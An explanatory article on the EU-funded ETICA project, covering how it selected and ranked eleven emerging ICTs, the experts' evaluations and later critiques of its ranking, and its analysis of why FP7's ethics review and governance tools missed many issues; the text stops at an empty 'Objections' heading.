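# ETICA's ranking of emerging technologies and its ethics recommendations to the European Union

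## What was ETICA, and what did it set out to judge?

ETICA (Ethical Issues of Emerging ICT Applications) was a European research project on information and communication technology (ICT) that ran from April 2009 to May 2011. Its researchers tried to predict which information technologies would matter to society within 10 to 15 years, what ethical problems they might bring, and what the European Union could do about those problems in advance. The European Commission funded the project under the Seventh Framework Programme (FP7), the EU's research funding programme for 2007 to 2013. CORDIS, the Commission's database of funded research, lists it under a 2008 call named Science in Society. *Identifying downside of social networking*, a report in the trade publication New Electronics, put the project's worth at €1 million.

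Bernd Carsten Stahl, a specialist in the ethics of computing at De Montfort University in Leicester, coordinated 12 partners from seven member states. The partner list in 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Ethical Issues of Emerging ICT Applications* includes four partners in the United Kingdom (then still a member), two each in Germany and Belgium, and one each in Finland, Hungary and Poland. Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands also took part. Stahl also lists Sweden among the countries involved. Most partners were universities and research institutes, but the consortium also included an association of small businesses and another for electronic identity and security.

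The work had four steps. The consortium first identified the technologies, then collected the ethical issues that scholars associated with them. Specialists in law, gender studies, technology assessment and the ethics of European institutions then evaluated the results and ranked the technologies. Finally, Philippe Goujon of the University of Namur led a study of governance, meaning the rules, bodies and procedures through which the EU identifies and handles ethical issues. The consortium based its recommendations on all four steps.

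Two bodies in Brussels recur in the project's history. STOA, the Science and Technology Options Assessment panel, provides the European Parliament with studies of new technology, which individual members can request. Epthinktank (2018), the blog of the Parliament's research service, describes one on technology and the labour market, which a Bulgarian member requested and the Austrian Institute of Technology carried out. STOA co-hosted ETICA's final event in the Parliament on 31 March 2011. The EGE, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, advises the European Commission on ethics and reports directly to the Commission's President.

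The case for starting early rests on a problem that David Collingridge described around 1980, which is the starting point of Stahl's chapter in *Towards Responsible Research and Innovation in the Information and Communication Technologies*. While a technology is being designed, its makers can easily change it, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is usually too far along to redirect. ETICA tried to provide some usable knowledge while change was still easy.

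### What counted as an emerging ICT

In systems theory, an emergent property arises from the interaction of many parts and is hard to predict. Stahl (2011) therefore concedes in *What Does the Future Hold?* that research to determine emerging technologies is almost a contradiction in terms. The consortium got round this problem by calling a technology emerging if it was likely to become socially and economically relevant within 10 to 15 years, or by roughly 2020 to 2025. Research usually takes about that long to turn into widespread products, so technologies that would matter by then should already have been in laboratories, where researchers could find them.

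ETICA also had to limit what it meant by "technology", because there are endless devices and uses for them. It used the word only for high-level socio-technical systems that imply a view of human beings and could change how people interact with the world. Ambient intelligence fits this definition, but a sensor or an algorithm does not. Promoters of ambient intelligence see people as wanting constant support from surroundings that adapt to them, and engineers could build such surroundings with different combinations of sensors, networks and algorithms.

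This made the task finite but had a drawback. Stahl points out in *What Future?* that people can describe ambient intelligence as a relief from chores or as a means of surveillance, and that there is no sure way to tell which description is right before anyone has used the technology. ETICA was therefore judging promoters' written visions more than products.

### From 107 technologies to eleven

The consortium drew its candidate technologies from two kinds of text. It used government and funding documents, such as national research strategies and FP7's calls for proposals, on the reasoning that funders shape what researchers study. It also used publications by research institutions, whose staff know what research is under way. The project's *Emerging technologies report* by Ikonen, Kanerva and colleagues (2010) describes the method as an analysis of discourses, which partners in different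 locations carried out in a shared online database.

Members of the steering committee first ran a pilot in which they tried to identify the emerging technologies in three documents, compared their results, and concluded that they needed common rules. They drew up a grid with three kinds of entry: technologies, the most general kind (such as the future internet); application examples, which were uses of technology in a particular setting (such as service robots for the elderly); and artefacts, which were concrete implementations (such as a wireless sensor network). Readers also noted the budget, time scale and target audience, along with any social impacts or critical issues that the text raised. Each team member then analysed three texts, and colleagues reviewed the results. They still disagreed about which items were technologies and which were only applications, but Stahl reports that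 they found much the same main items, and that the consortium accepted this as sufficient because the documents overlapped heavily and later stages would test the findings.

The consortium analysed 27 documents, stopping when further reading turned up nothing new. The documents yielded 107 technologies, 70 application examples and a list of artefacts. The consortium merged components into the larger systems they served, which left about 20 technologies, then reduced these to eleven over several rounds of discussion, partly with outside experts. It dropped items that were really applications, that offered no insight into a vision of how humans relate to the world, or that fell outside ICT. The outside experts were unpaid and mainly checked the descriptions for factual errors, so the final selection seems to have rested largely on the consortium's own judgement.

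The eleven emerging ICTs were:

- Affective computing: systems that recognise, simulate or respond to human emotions, using cues such as tone of voice, facial expression or heart rate.
- Ambient intelligence: computing that disappears into the surroundings and adapts to the people there, as in a house that sets heating and lighting to its occupants' tastes or a refrigerator that reorders food.
- Artificial intelligence: software for tasks that would otherwise take human reasoning or learning.
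- Bioelectronics: electronic devices that work in or with the living body, for instance as implants, to monitor or enhance what it does.
- Cloud computing: storage and processing on a provider's remote machines in place of the user's own.
- Future internet: a network that also connects everyday objects (the internet of things) and attaches machine-readable meaning to data (the semantic web).
- Human-machine symbiosis: a coupling of person and machine so close that the machine extends the person's own abilities.
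- Neuroelectronics: devices that read signals from the brain and nervous system or act on them.
- Quantum computing: computers that exploit the behaviour of matter at the subatomic scale to do some calculations far faster.
- Robotics: machines that sense their environment and act in it physically, with more or less independence.
- Virtual and augmented reality: artificial environments that surround the user, and digital layers over the real one.

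The entries are uneven, as the consortium knew. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the project's own account of its work, acknowledges that most of the eleven might belong under ambient intelligence and that bioelectronics and neuroelectronics largely overlap. Some entries were hardly emerging. Cloud computing has an entry although it was already in use, while social networking has none, even though New Electronics used Facebook, Twitter and MySpace as examples when it introduced the project to its readers.

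A more serious limit is that the sources included FP7 calls, so a project funded by FP7 was partly repeating what FP7 already planned to fund. The list is good evidence of what European funders and laboratories expected, but weaker evidence of what was coming from elsewhere. Stahl grants that the choice of texts was narrow and suggests that media reports or even fiction would have widened it. The consortium also sought outside checks. In *ETICA Workshop on Computer Ethics*, Stahl and Flick mention focus groups with technology users, a survey of people leading development projects, and a comparison with lists from other futures research.

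### Where the ethical issues came from

A team at Delft University of Technology collected the ethical issues from the literature on ICT ethics. It accepted as an ethical issue whatever that literature presented as one, rather than applying a moral theory such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics to each technology. Stahl and Flick call this approach descriptive and pluralist. The team first used a software tool to see which terms occurred close together in the literature, then reviewed each of the eleven technologies, starting from its defining features. When those features were too abstract to identify any issues, the team looked at examples of applications, and when it found nothing relevant in ICT ethics, it turned to neighbouring fields.

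This kept the researchers' own moral views largely out of the catalogue, but it also limited the catalogue to what scholars had already written about. They had written extensively about artificial intelligence, robotics and human-machine symbiosis, but almost nothing about quantum computing and bioelectronics. For quantum computing, the team found little beyond the worry that such machines might break current encryption, which would affect security and perhaps free speech. For bioelectronics, it found mostly concerns that neuroelectronics also raises, such as safety, informed consent and use on children. The entries for these two technologies are thin because few papers existed, so their length is not evidence that the technologies are harmless.

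Many of the issues were familiar and already subject to some regulation: privacy, data protection, intellectual property and security. They appear under nearly every heading, though in different forms. A mobile robot can collect data where a fixed camera cannot. A cloud provider may use its customers' data in ways they did not foresee, and affective computing could produce large databases of people's emotional states. The final report notes that several of these issues, especially those of the future internet, are more acute versions of existing internet problems.

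The less regulated issues are harder to assign to any existing authority. Autonomy is the most common of them. Neuroelectronics might strengthen or weaken people's control over their own minds, and systems that decide on a user's behalf leave the user fewer decisions to make. Persuasion is an issue for affective computing, because a machine that reads emotions can also influence them, even enough to change how people behave. Liability is unclear for robots that act without direct instruction and for cloud computing, where so many parties contribute to a service that nobody can say who caused a failure. Stahl and Flick also report a question from the analysis of brain imaging about whether a person could be held to account for a "criminal thought" as if it were a crime.

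Two further concerns, power and the view of what a human is, are clearest when one compares the eleven descriptions, as Stahl did. Many of the technologies are meant to work unnoticed and anticipate what the user wants, which requires a model of the user's body, thoughts and feelings. The assumptions in that model then have power over anyone who relies on the system. Stahl found those assumptions crude, because the source documents mostly describe people as predictable users with consistent preferences who will welcome the technology, and rarely mention that someone might refuse it. He admits that his reading is somewhat gloomy, partly on purpose, to offset the documents' cheerful tone.

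The issues also varied in how speculative they were. Some under robotics and affective computing concerned machines that no laboratory was then close to building, while newspapers were already covering other issues.

The project tested its findings on outsiders at least twice. *Normative issues workshop report*, by Heersmink, Timmermans and colleagues, records a meeting of 44 participants in Tarragona in April 2010. At a summer school that August, more technically minded participants each chose one of the technologies and listed its ethical issues. Stahl and Flick compared the answers with ETICA's analysis and found considerable overlap, though the participants thought more about particular uses. For neuroelectronics, they also raised torture and deliberate changes of personality, which ETICA's analysis had not specifically covered. The agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation,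 because the participants worked from ETICA's own descriptions of the technologies, and the template for these included a heading for critical issues.

### How much ETICA claimed

The consortium classed its work as foresight rather than forecasting. Forecasters try to predict what will happen, whereas foresight involves setting out several possible futures so that people can decide which they want and what to do now to get there. Stahl calls the list of eleven technologies "a good guess". He thinks it is very unlikely to be complete and very likely to contain redundancies, and he accepts that another method might have led to different results.

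The final report on CORDIS goes further and states that any of the consortium's predictions may be wrong. The technologies may never become important, the ethical issues may not appear or may take another form, the governance recommendations may not work, and the project may have missed the technologies that matter most. The report also calls the findings a snapshot that will date quickly. The consortium still claimed that its contributions to public and political debate were well grounded and reasonable to discuss.

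The report defends this uncertain exercise on the grounds that imperfect knowledge beforehand is better than reacting afterwards. Governments already plan on predictions of population and tax revenue that they know to be fallible. With ICT, the report argues, societies usually wait for a scandal, look for someone to blame, and only then ask how to prevent the next one, by which time any remedy has to fit around systems already in place. This is a reasonable argument for some kind of foresight, but it does not show that this particular list was right. Stahl's own test for the method is that the futures it describes be plausible, interesting and open to discussion, and a mistaken list could pass that test.

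## How did the experts rank the technologies, and does the ranking hold up?

Four teams assessed the eleven technologies, each from the perspective of its own field. ITAS, a technology assessment institute in Karlsruhe, led this stage and did the technology assessment itself. *ETICA*, the institute's project page, lists three partners: Steinbeis University in Berlin, which covered the ethics of European institutions; the Eötvös Károly Policy Institute in Budapest, which covered law; and the University of Łódź, which covered gender.

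### Four evaluations

The legal team first checked whether EU law mentioned these technologies at all. In *Regulating the future?*, Szekely, Szabo and Vissy searched a commercial database of the whole body of EU law for 50 terms, between two and seven for each technology. They got 182 hits, but this overstates the number of separate measures because many hits were drafts, opinions and amended versions of the same decision. "Artificial intelligence" appeared in 39 documents and "ambient intelligence" in 23, while "bioelectronics" appeared in none. Some hits were accidental, such as "autonomous agent" in a court opinion about people deciding how to live their lives. Only two hits were binding regulations, and neither contained rules on emerging technologies.

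The team concluded that EU lawmakers had paid these technologies minimal attention, with the internet of things as a partial exception. A keyword search probably exaggerates the gap, though, because data protection law applies even to technologies it doesn't name. The team itself favoured laws that don't name specific technologies.

When considering future law, the team sorted ten of the technologies into three groups, leaving out quantum computing. It thought network-based technologies (ambient intelligence, cloud computing and the future internet) would require the least legal change, because lawmakers could extend existing data protection rules to them. The team wanted to apply one of these rules, purpose limitation, which allows the use of personal data only for a specified purpose, to technologies as a whole. For cloud computing, it also asked lawmakers to settle which country's authority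 supervises data that crosses borders, and to restrict the use of territories with weak data protection.

AI-based technologies (artificial intelligence, robotics and affective computing) would require changes to several branches of law. The team proposed legal guarantees that people would know whether they were dealing with a human or an intelligent system. It also wanted manufacturers to build an emergency shutdown into advanced robots, and lawmakers to ban torturing or humiliating robots that closely resemble humans or animals, whether or not robots have rights of their own.

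The last group, interface technologies, consisted of human-machine symbiosis, neuroelectronics, bioelectronics, and virtual and augmented reality. For these, the team thought the law should specify the legitimate purposes of each application. An implant might give its owner an unfair advantage, but checking who has one would invade people's privacy. Owners might also need exemptions from general rules, much as some countries exempt people with pacemakers from the seat-belt law.

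Rafael Capurro and Michael Nagenborg assessed how likely each technology was to conflict with values that European institutions had already endorsed. They took these values, such as human dignity, freedom, privacy and justice, from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the opinions of the EGE and national ethics committees, and other official documents. According to the final report on CORDIS, they found a "very high" likelihood of ethical trouble for ambient intelligence, human-machine symbiosis, neuroelectronics and robotics, so far as these affected human dignity. They rated the likelihood as high for affective computing, artificial intelligence, bioelectronics, and virtual and augmented reality. The report gives no rating for cloud computing, the future internet or quantum computing.

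The Łódź team reviewed over 100 publications to see whether and how the literature on each technology dealt with gender. It found little on neuroelectronics and quantum computing, and minimal attention to gender in work on human-machine symbiosis and robotics, so it could not easily estimate the effects of these technologies. It judged that six others could improve gender equality in the labour market: affective computing, ambient intelligence, augmented reality, artificial intelligence, bioelectronics and cloud computing. The team's evaluation was the only one of the four to report mainly benefits.

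ITAS wrote a small case study of each technology, drawing on existing assessments, to estimate how likely and how urgent controversy was and when the technology would be widely used. It tried to separate hype from likely reality. It cited artificial intelligence as a field with a promising core that had gone through two "winters" after failing to meet exaggerated expectations. ITAS concluded that all eleven technologies raised enough concern to justify ethical or social analysis when funders evaluate research proposals. For quantum and cloud computing, it advised watching developments first, because the practical applications were still unclear. This was odd advice for cloud computing, which companies were already selling.

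### From four evaluations to one list

Experts discussed the four evaluations at a workshop. The consortium combined the evaluations into a single report and a ranking with seven places, using an assessment grid it had drawn up at the start of the project. Stahl repeats most of the ranking in *How to Address Ethics of Emerging ICTs*.

Ambient intelligence ranked first. Virtual and augmented reality and the future internet took the next two places, and artificial intelligence, robotics and affective computing tied for fourth. Human-machine symbiosis and neuroelectronics were fifth, bioelectronics and cloud computing were fifth or lower, and quantum computing was last, in seventh place.

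The table sets some of these places beside the results of three of the evaluations.

| Technology | Law | Ethics of European institutions | Gender | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient intelligence | Extend existing rules | Very high | Could improve equality | 1 |
| Artificial intelligence | Change several branches of law | High | Could improve equality | 4 |
| Affective computing | Change several branches of law | High | Could improve equality | 4 |
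| Robotics | Change several branches of law | Very high | Minimal attention in the literature | 4 |
| Human-machine symbiosis | Specify legitimate purposes | Very high | Minimal attention in the literature | 5 |
| Neuroelectronics | Specify legitimate purposes | Very high | Little attention in the literature | 5 |
| Quantum computing | Not among those examined | No rating reported | Little attention in the literature | 7 |

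The last column does not seem to follow from the others. Capurro and Nagenborg rated human-machine symbiosis and neuroelectronics above artificial intelligence and affective computing, yet the first two finished below the other two. The final report gives no weights that would explain this. The most likely explanation is timing, since the published criteria for the ranking were how likely a technology was to come into existence and how likely it was to raise ethical debate. Devices that connect to the brain may have seemed further off than software that reads faces. But this is a guess, and a reader in 2011 who disagreed with the order could not have identified which step to dispute.

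The criteria also differ from the stated aim. ETICA's original objective on CORDIS was to "grade and rank foreseeable ethical risks". The final report describes the goal in one place as ranking technologies by the severity of their issues, and in another as ranking the issues by severity and likelihood. Neither published criterion measures severity, so a technology that is certain to arrive and cause many mild arguments would outrank one that might arrive and do grave harm.

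In any case, the amount of public debate is a poor measure of how serious an ethical problem is. Brey (2012), a philosopher of technology at the University of Twente, gives two reasons in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, where he criticises a method that uses scenarios to predict moral controversies. He argues that important problems can escape public notice because the technology is complex or opaque, and that people can get worked up over problems that rest on a misunderstanding. He does not direct this argument at ETICA, but it applies equally to a ranking based on expected debate.

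Ranking technologies instead of issues also makes the result less useful to policymakers. Privacy comes up under nearly all eleven technologies, but the ranking does not show whether it matters more than autonomy or liability. The ranking also favours broad categories, because a category that contains others is at least as likely as they are to appear in some form and cause controversy. Most of the eleven could belong under ambient intelligence, so its breadth may partly explain why it ranked first.

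### What outsiders thought

The summer-school workshop of August 2010 tested ETICA's list of issues but not its ranking, because nobody asked the participants to put the technologies in order. Stahl and Flick report discussions of eight of the eleven technologies. The missing three are artificial intelligence, human-machine symbiosis and ambient intelligence. One of these ranked first, so the workshop did not test the issues listed for the top technology.

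In their introduction, Stahl and Flick promise "substantial differences" between the participants and ETICA's experts, but their detailed comparison better supports the overlap they report in their conclusion. On cloud computing, for example, both groups worried about who controls the data and about customers who cannot leave a provider. On robotics, the participants focused more on particular uses. They asked whether swarms of military robots could identify the right targets, and what it would mean to kill by remote control from an office. ETICA's analysis dealt more with robots' autonomy, responsibility and possible rights. On affective computing, participants suggested that games companies could use players' emotions to find the most addictive parts of a game, while ETICA had a more general concern about manipulation.

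Participants also returned often to privacy, but that was the summer school's theme. When discussing quantum computing, they drifted into questions such as what reality is, and one argued that a scientific instrument raises no ethical issues. They seem to have had as little basis for their judgments as the experts did.

A survey of industry practitioners bears more directly on the ranking. In *Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, Prior and Rogerson adapted a questionnaire that ETICA had sent to researchers and gave it to experienced members of a professional body for ICT. Nearly half of the respondents worked in cloud computing, and the next largest group worked on the future internet. Cloud computing was also prominent among the technologies of the future that they named. Only half said that anyone had foreseen ethical, social or legal problems in their projects, and nearly 80% had not considered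 gender. The problems they named mostly concerned data protection, privacy and security. The remedies were often technical, although one project had cancelled part of its work.

These were interim results. Prior and Rogerson do not say how many practitioners responded, and they promise a comparison with ETICA's researchers but do not yet report one. People also tend to think their own field has a future. Even so, the practitioners took cloud computing more seriously than ETICA's evaluators did.

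### Brey's criticisms and the verdict of TechEthos

Brey calls ETICA's method possibly the most elaborate ethical approach to emerging technologies developed by then. In a second paper from the same year, *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*, he adds "and promising" to that description and adopts the method's three stages of identifying issues, evaluating them and recommending how to govern them. He also has three objections to the method.

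One of Brey's objections is that ETICA claimed to use futures studies, the research field that examines possible and probable futures, but relied mostly on texts unrelated to it. He notes that many of the works it cites come from ethics and computer science journals. But he conflates the ethics literature, where ETICA found its issues, with the funding and research documents on which it based its picture of the future. The objection still holds, because a funding programme describes what someone wants to pay for, and its writers need not have studied whether it will happen.

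Brey also doubts ETICA's assumption that published discussion of future technologies is as reliable a guide to the future as any available. He thinks the project should have examined each prediction, and the method behind it, before basing an ethical analysis on it, though he grants that ETICA did some independent foresight work to validate its predictions. This objection is the most damaging of the three. European funders and laboratories read one another's work, so their documents can share errors, and combining many documents does not remove an error they share.

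He also complains that the ethical analyses are too general. The robotics analysis, for instance, mostly covers issues that any robot might raise and discusses only a few types of robot in detail. Stahl and Flick had already partly conceded this when they asked how ethical discussions could include more detailed analyses of applications, after seeing how readily the summer-school participants turned to concrete uses. ETICA's usual defence is that it offered only plausible futures. That addresses a charge of overconfidence, but it does not explain why the consortium did so little to sift the predictions it collected.

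Brey's later survey of the field, *Ethics of Emerging Technology* (2017), counts ETICA among the "anticipatory" approaches, which combine ethics with foresight. Brey considers these the only approaches capable of detailed and comprehensive forward-looking analysis, but warns that foresight has often been completely wrong and works better over one to five years than over thirty. ETICA looked 10 to 15 years ahead, which is between the two.

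TechEthos, an EU-funded project on the ethics of new technologies that ran from 2021 to 2023, reviewed ETICA's method among others when choosing its own. In *Enhancement of Ethical Frameworks and Outline of Detailed Ethics Framework*, Bhalla, Cannizzaro and colleagues (2023) credit ETICA with going beyond a list of issues to make recommendations for policymakers, industry and civil society. They also note that "emerging ICT" was difficult to define. TechEthos had already selected its technologies by other means, so they thought only ETICA's search of the literature for ethical issues might be useful. They do not use the ranking, which they describe, as Brey does, as an ordering of issues. The review is not fully independent, because De Montfort University led it and had also coordinated ETICA.

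TechEthos started instead from Brey's own alternative, anticipatory technology ethics, which examines a technology, the devices built from it and their uses separately. In *From speculation to reality*, Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) found gaps in Brey's approach too. The approach treated some foresight work as optional, relied mainly on experts, paid too little attention to how effects vary with the time horizon, and focused on harms at the expense of benefits.

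Bhalla, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *An Ethical Framework for Emerging Technologies*, list ETICA among the existing frameworks but do not select it for the combined method they propose. Without naming ETICA, they criticize most existing frameworks for having no "futures" element and some for assessing a technology only at a single moment. The first criticism hardly applies to ETICA, which was designed to look 10 to 15 years ahead. The second is fairer, because ETICA assessed the technologies once and had no procedure for revising the results. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their own framework in practice.

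### The ranking in 2026

The period ETICA looked ahead to has now passed. The ranking gave no dates or thresholds for individual places, so nobody can score it precisely, but four of the technologies can be ranked again today on ETICA's own two criteria.

ETICA ranked artificial intelligence too low. In 2026 people around the world use AI to write text and software, and the EU has had a regulation devoted to it since 2024. AI would now rank at or near the top both for having arrived and for causing debate. ITAS's caution was understandable after two AI winters, but ITAS relied too much on the field's past disappointments to predict its future. The ethical issues identified for AI have held up better than its ranking. The list that Bhalla and colleagues reproduce includes responsibility, surveillance and the replacement of human workers, all still debated. It omits the use of copyrighted work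 to train models, and convincing fake images and voices. The legal team's proposal that people should know when they are dealing with a machine also has a counterpart in the 2024 regulation, though this isn't evidence that ETICA influenced it.

Cloud computing is the clearest example of a wrong forecast. The final report published on CORDIS questioned its "true importance", on the grounds that it repackaged older ideas and might remain restricted to certain applications or types of users. Cloud computing has since become an ordinary way for businesses to store data and run software, and most people who use an AI system reach it through the cloud. The name has not changed, so the prediction is easy to compare with the outcome. The evaluators were right that the idea was not new, but that had little effect on how widely it spread.

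The term "ambient intelligence" is now rare, but companies sell devices of the kind it described, such as smart speakers, connected thermostats and health-tracking watches, under names like "smart home" and "internet of things". When Brey listed examples of emerging technologies in 2017, he included the internet of things, service robots and augmented reality, but not ambient intelligence. People still argue about what the devices record. The full vision, in which a person's surroundings anticipate their needs without being asked, is still far from ordinary life, so the first-place ranking was partly right about the technology but wrong about how complete it would be.

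TechEthos studied "neurotechnologies" and "digital extended reality", which largely correspond to ETICA's neuroelectronics and its virtual and augmented reality. ETICA had expected both to matter by about 2025, but a decade after that forecast TechEthos still classed them as emerging. This suggests that the evaluators expected too much too soon from virtual and augmented reality, which ETICA placed in its top three.

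Quantum computing came last because the evaluators doubted that it would mature within about ten years, and they were right. Companies offer access to quantum computers, but these machines are not yet part of everyday computing. The low ranking was nevertheless a poor guide to when governments needed to act, because someone can copy encrypted data now and wait for a quantum computer that can decrypt it. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST therefore published its first encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, years before such a computer was expected.

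## What did ETICA find wrong with the EU's ethics review?

In FP7, acting on a ranking like ETICA's was mainly the job of ethics review, in which the Commission checked research proposals for ethical problems before funding them. ETICA's researchers concluded that ethics review would miss many of the issues they had collected. Stahl argued that this was because the procedure came from medicine and suited technology badly. Goujon, Stephen Rainey and Catherine Flick thought there was a more basic problem, which was that experts decided what counted as an ethical issue and the people who would live with the technology had little say.

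### How FP7 reviewed a proposal

Applicants first filled in an ethics checklist. According to Stahl, the technical experts who evaluated the proposal also assessed the checklist, and if they flagged the project as ethically relevant, an ethics review panel examined it. Whether a panel saw a project therefore depended on technical experts working from the answers of applicants who wanted the grant. Goujon and Flick, in *Ethical Governance for Emerging ICT*, add that developers tend to overlook ethical issues because they see ethical analysis as an obstacle to technical or economic progress.

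The Commission also issued guidelines for ICT research, asking applicants to consider what their work could mean for privacy and autonomy, assess risks in advance, obtain informed consent from participants, and follow national and European law. For implants, the guidelines covered the product as well as the research, and researchers were to develop an implant only if a less invasive device could not do the same job. The Commission also told applicants that ethics goes beyond obeying the law, which is close to ETICA's own view. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether the review procedure served the EU's stated aims, and Stahl thought it fell short of the EU's rhetoric about its values.

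### A procedure borrowed from medicine

In his chapter of *Towards Responsible Research and Innovation in the Information and Communication Technologies*, Stahl traces FP7's ethics review to the research ethics committees that took shape in the 1950s and 1960s to protect the people scientists experimented on. The review relied heavily on the same biomedical ethics. Stahl grants that this gives reviewers clear guidance and plenty of precedents when a project intervenes directly in someone's body.

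The biomedical model relies on informed consent, in which participants learn what a study involves before agreeing to take part. This works well in a drug trial, where the person who consents is also the person at risk. But individuals consent one at a time, so a review centred on consent tends to neglect changes to society. Consent also covers only the study, and most people affected by a technology will encounter it later, as a product.

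Stahl also thinks the model takes the value of the research for granted. This is often reasonable in medicine, where few people object to curing a disease and reviewers can concentrate on how the researchers treat their subjects. But people may dispute the purpose of a technical project, and the model gives reviewers no particular reason to question it.

His last complaint is that the checklist can give applicants the impression that ethics consists of a fixed set of problems, and that they have finished once they have ticked the boxes. This is a particular weakness with emerging technologies, whose problems may be too new to be on any list.

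Stahl concludes that ethics review is "structurally unable" to address most of the more interesting issues that ETICA identified. His premises support the slightly weaker conclusion that nothing in the procedure's design led a panel towards those issues, though a thoughtful panel could still have raised them.

ETICA tried to work out which issues an ethics review would catch. The researchers sorted the issues into categories and looked more closely at two, the impact on individuals and the consequences for society. They coloured an issue green if it was well established and the checklist and panel would probably identify it, yellow if the outcome was less clear, and red if the current approach was unlikely to address it. The colours were the researchers' own predictions, and Stahl reports no comparison with the decisions of real panels, the obvious way to test them.

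An invented example shows this kind of gap. Suppose researchers want to put sensors in the homes of thirty older volunteers to detect falls. The volunteers read a description of the study, sign consent forms and may leave at any time, and the team encrypts the data and deletes them at the end. An ethics panel would have good reason to approve the study. Ten years later, the sensors are an ordinary product. Relatives visit less often because an app reports that all is well, the local council cuts its home visits, and an insurer charges more to people who refuse the device. The sensors also record cleaners and grandchildren, who never signed anything. None of this breaches the volunteers' consent, which covered only the study.

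### Why good rules can fail

Goujon and his colleagues doubted that a better checklist and a broader panel would solve much of the problem, as one might infer from Stahl's criticisms. *etica deliverable 4.1* (Goujon and Flick, 2010) reviewed existing approaches to the governance of ethics so that ETICA could recommend a better one. The team then developed a theory of why such approaches fail.

The theory is about norms, which are rules for what people ought to do. According to the final report on CORDIS, people must understand a norm before they can accept it, and they understand it through their own beliefs, values, history, culture and religion. Someone who writes a rule without regard to this context cannot assume that anyone will follow it, however good the intentions.

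Rainey and Goujon, writing in the same volume as Stahl, illustrate this with a society that values privacy. It might put cameras on every street corner to catch snoopers, or ban cameras altogether. Both policies follow from the same principle, so a government or research project cannot decide what to do from the principle alone. The choice depends on what privacy means to the people concerned.

A committee may also give excellent reasons for a rule that changes nobody's behaviour. Goujon and Flick think most ethical guidelines have no effect because their drafters do not consider how people will apply them. They say ethics in EU projects is often an "add-on", supplied by an expert who joins at some stage and whose presence serves as a kind of guarantee.

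Relying on experts widens the gap. Every field has habitual ways of seeing a problem, which the researchers call framings. A security engineer who examines the home sensors will probably think of encryption, and a lawyer will think of data protection. Neither is likely to think first of the daughter who stops visiting. Experts can also live very differently from the people affected, so the issues they identify may not be the ones those people experience.

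Inviting the public does not necessarily help. Rainey and Goujon call dialogue "part of a problem, not a solution in itself". Goujon and Flick draw on work by Joanna Goven, who studied public participation in technology assessment. When experts begin by informing the lay participants, the participants spend much of the later discussion clarifying what the experts said and have little time to form their own views. Organisers may try to correct for bias by inviting experts both for and against the technology, but these experts may share a profession and a social background, which makes the group look more diverse than it is.

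Rainey and Goujon wanted ethical reflexivity, the ability of the people in a project to question their own assumptions about what counts as an ethical issue, and for whom. They explain it with a distinction from the study of organisations. In single-loop learning, people change their methods when the results disappoint them. In double-loop learning, they also reconsider the values that led them to those methods. The home-sensor team would be doing single-loop learning if it responded to complaints by moving a sensor out of the bathroom, and double-loop learning if it asked whether older people wanted monitoring in the first place.

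### Four questions and five old tools

The final report on CORDIS reduces the theory to four questions for assessing a project: what the ethical issues are, whom they concern, why they arise, and on what grounds someone decided they were issues. A checklist mainly covers the first. In the home-sensor case, the second would require the team to consider the cleaners, the grandchildren and the people who refuse the device. The fourth would require it to disclose the basis for its list of issues, even if, for example, it had taken the list from a form.

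The researchers thought that projects used the EU's existing tools too late, often to authorise a decision that had already been made. They suggested a new use for each tool rather than proposing to abolish them. The final report of EGAIS, a sister project on ethics governance that Goujon and Flick also worked on, was published on CORDIS and adds some detail.

- Guidelines and checklists would be a starting point for applicants' thinking. Completing the form would no longer be the end of the matter.
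- National ethics committees and public forums would hold real exchanges with the public, in place of consultation or one-way education.
- Expert panels would be open about the fields they speak for. They would help to describe the setting in which people will meet a technology, but would not decide alone what the issues are. EGAIS wanted discussions with non-experts to unsettle the experts' assumptions.
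- Ethics review would become a conversation in which reviewers and applicants learn from each other, as well as a check on legal compliance. EGAIS proposed leading questions and open-ended training for this.
- Follow-up and audit would use a questionnaire based on the theory of norms, to keep a team thinking about ethics after the project had started. Applicants and reviewers would use it too.

The first and last of these are hard to tell apart in practice, because busy applicants could learn the expected answers to the questionnaire's four questions as easily as they learned to tick boxes.

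### What EGAIS found in real projects

EGAIS provides most of the evidence about what EU-funded projects did. Its researchers emailed the leaders of 73 projects on ambient intelligence, received 19 completed questionnaires, and followed up seven of them with further questions or interviews. They also read the projects' public documents. Most of the projects had not considered ethical and social issues in their research design or during the work, and the rest dealt mostly with privacy and data security.

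The researchers then sorted the projects into four models of governance.

| Model | How a project handled ethics | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Left it to experts, mainly to win an ethics committee's approval | More than 60% |
| Revised standard | Left it to experts, and tried to reduce friction with the public and the media | More than 20% |
| Consultation | Asked the public for feedback on managing risks, but not on what counted as a risk | About 10% |
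| Co-construction | Defined the risks together with the people affected | None |

These results fit the theory well, but the sample is so small that 10% is about two projects, and three-quarters of the project leaders did not reply. The people who devised the four models also decided which one each project belonged to.

Two of EGAIS's findings fit poorly with the theory. In projects where ethics experts had strong input and took a real part in the work, project leaders were more aware of ethical issues, and the experts changed the projects' direction in important ways. EGAIS also judged technology assessment the most effective of the reflexivity tools the projects used, although Goujon and Flick had written that it "simply serves the technology". Both findings suggest that experts who are involved closely enough can do much of what the theory rules out.

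EGAIS then applied its method to other fields. It found co-construction in TRUSTNET and COWAM, two initiatives concerned with hazardous activities and radioactive waste, so the model is at least possible. But it concluded that both also had familiar limits. COWAM, for instance, had to consider future generations, whose context nobody can know. The same faults kept recurring, and EGAIS took this as a sign that its method worked in any field. A sceptic could object that if every project fails the test, it reveals little about any of them.

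By the end, EGAIS had also revised the theory that Goujon and Flick had relied on, which came from the "Louvain school" of Jacques Lenoble and Marc Maesschalck, who studied how people come to adopt norms. EGAIS decided that the school still gave too much weight to argument. People can agree that too much wine is bad for them and still fetch another bottle, because their motives also come from their history, their culture and how they see themselves. EGAIS therefore proposed "comprehensive proceduralism", in which assessors would listen to people's stories as well as their arguments and choose a different mix of procedures for each group.

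### Objections

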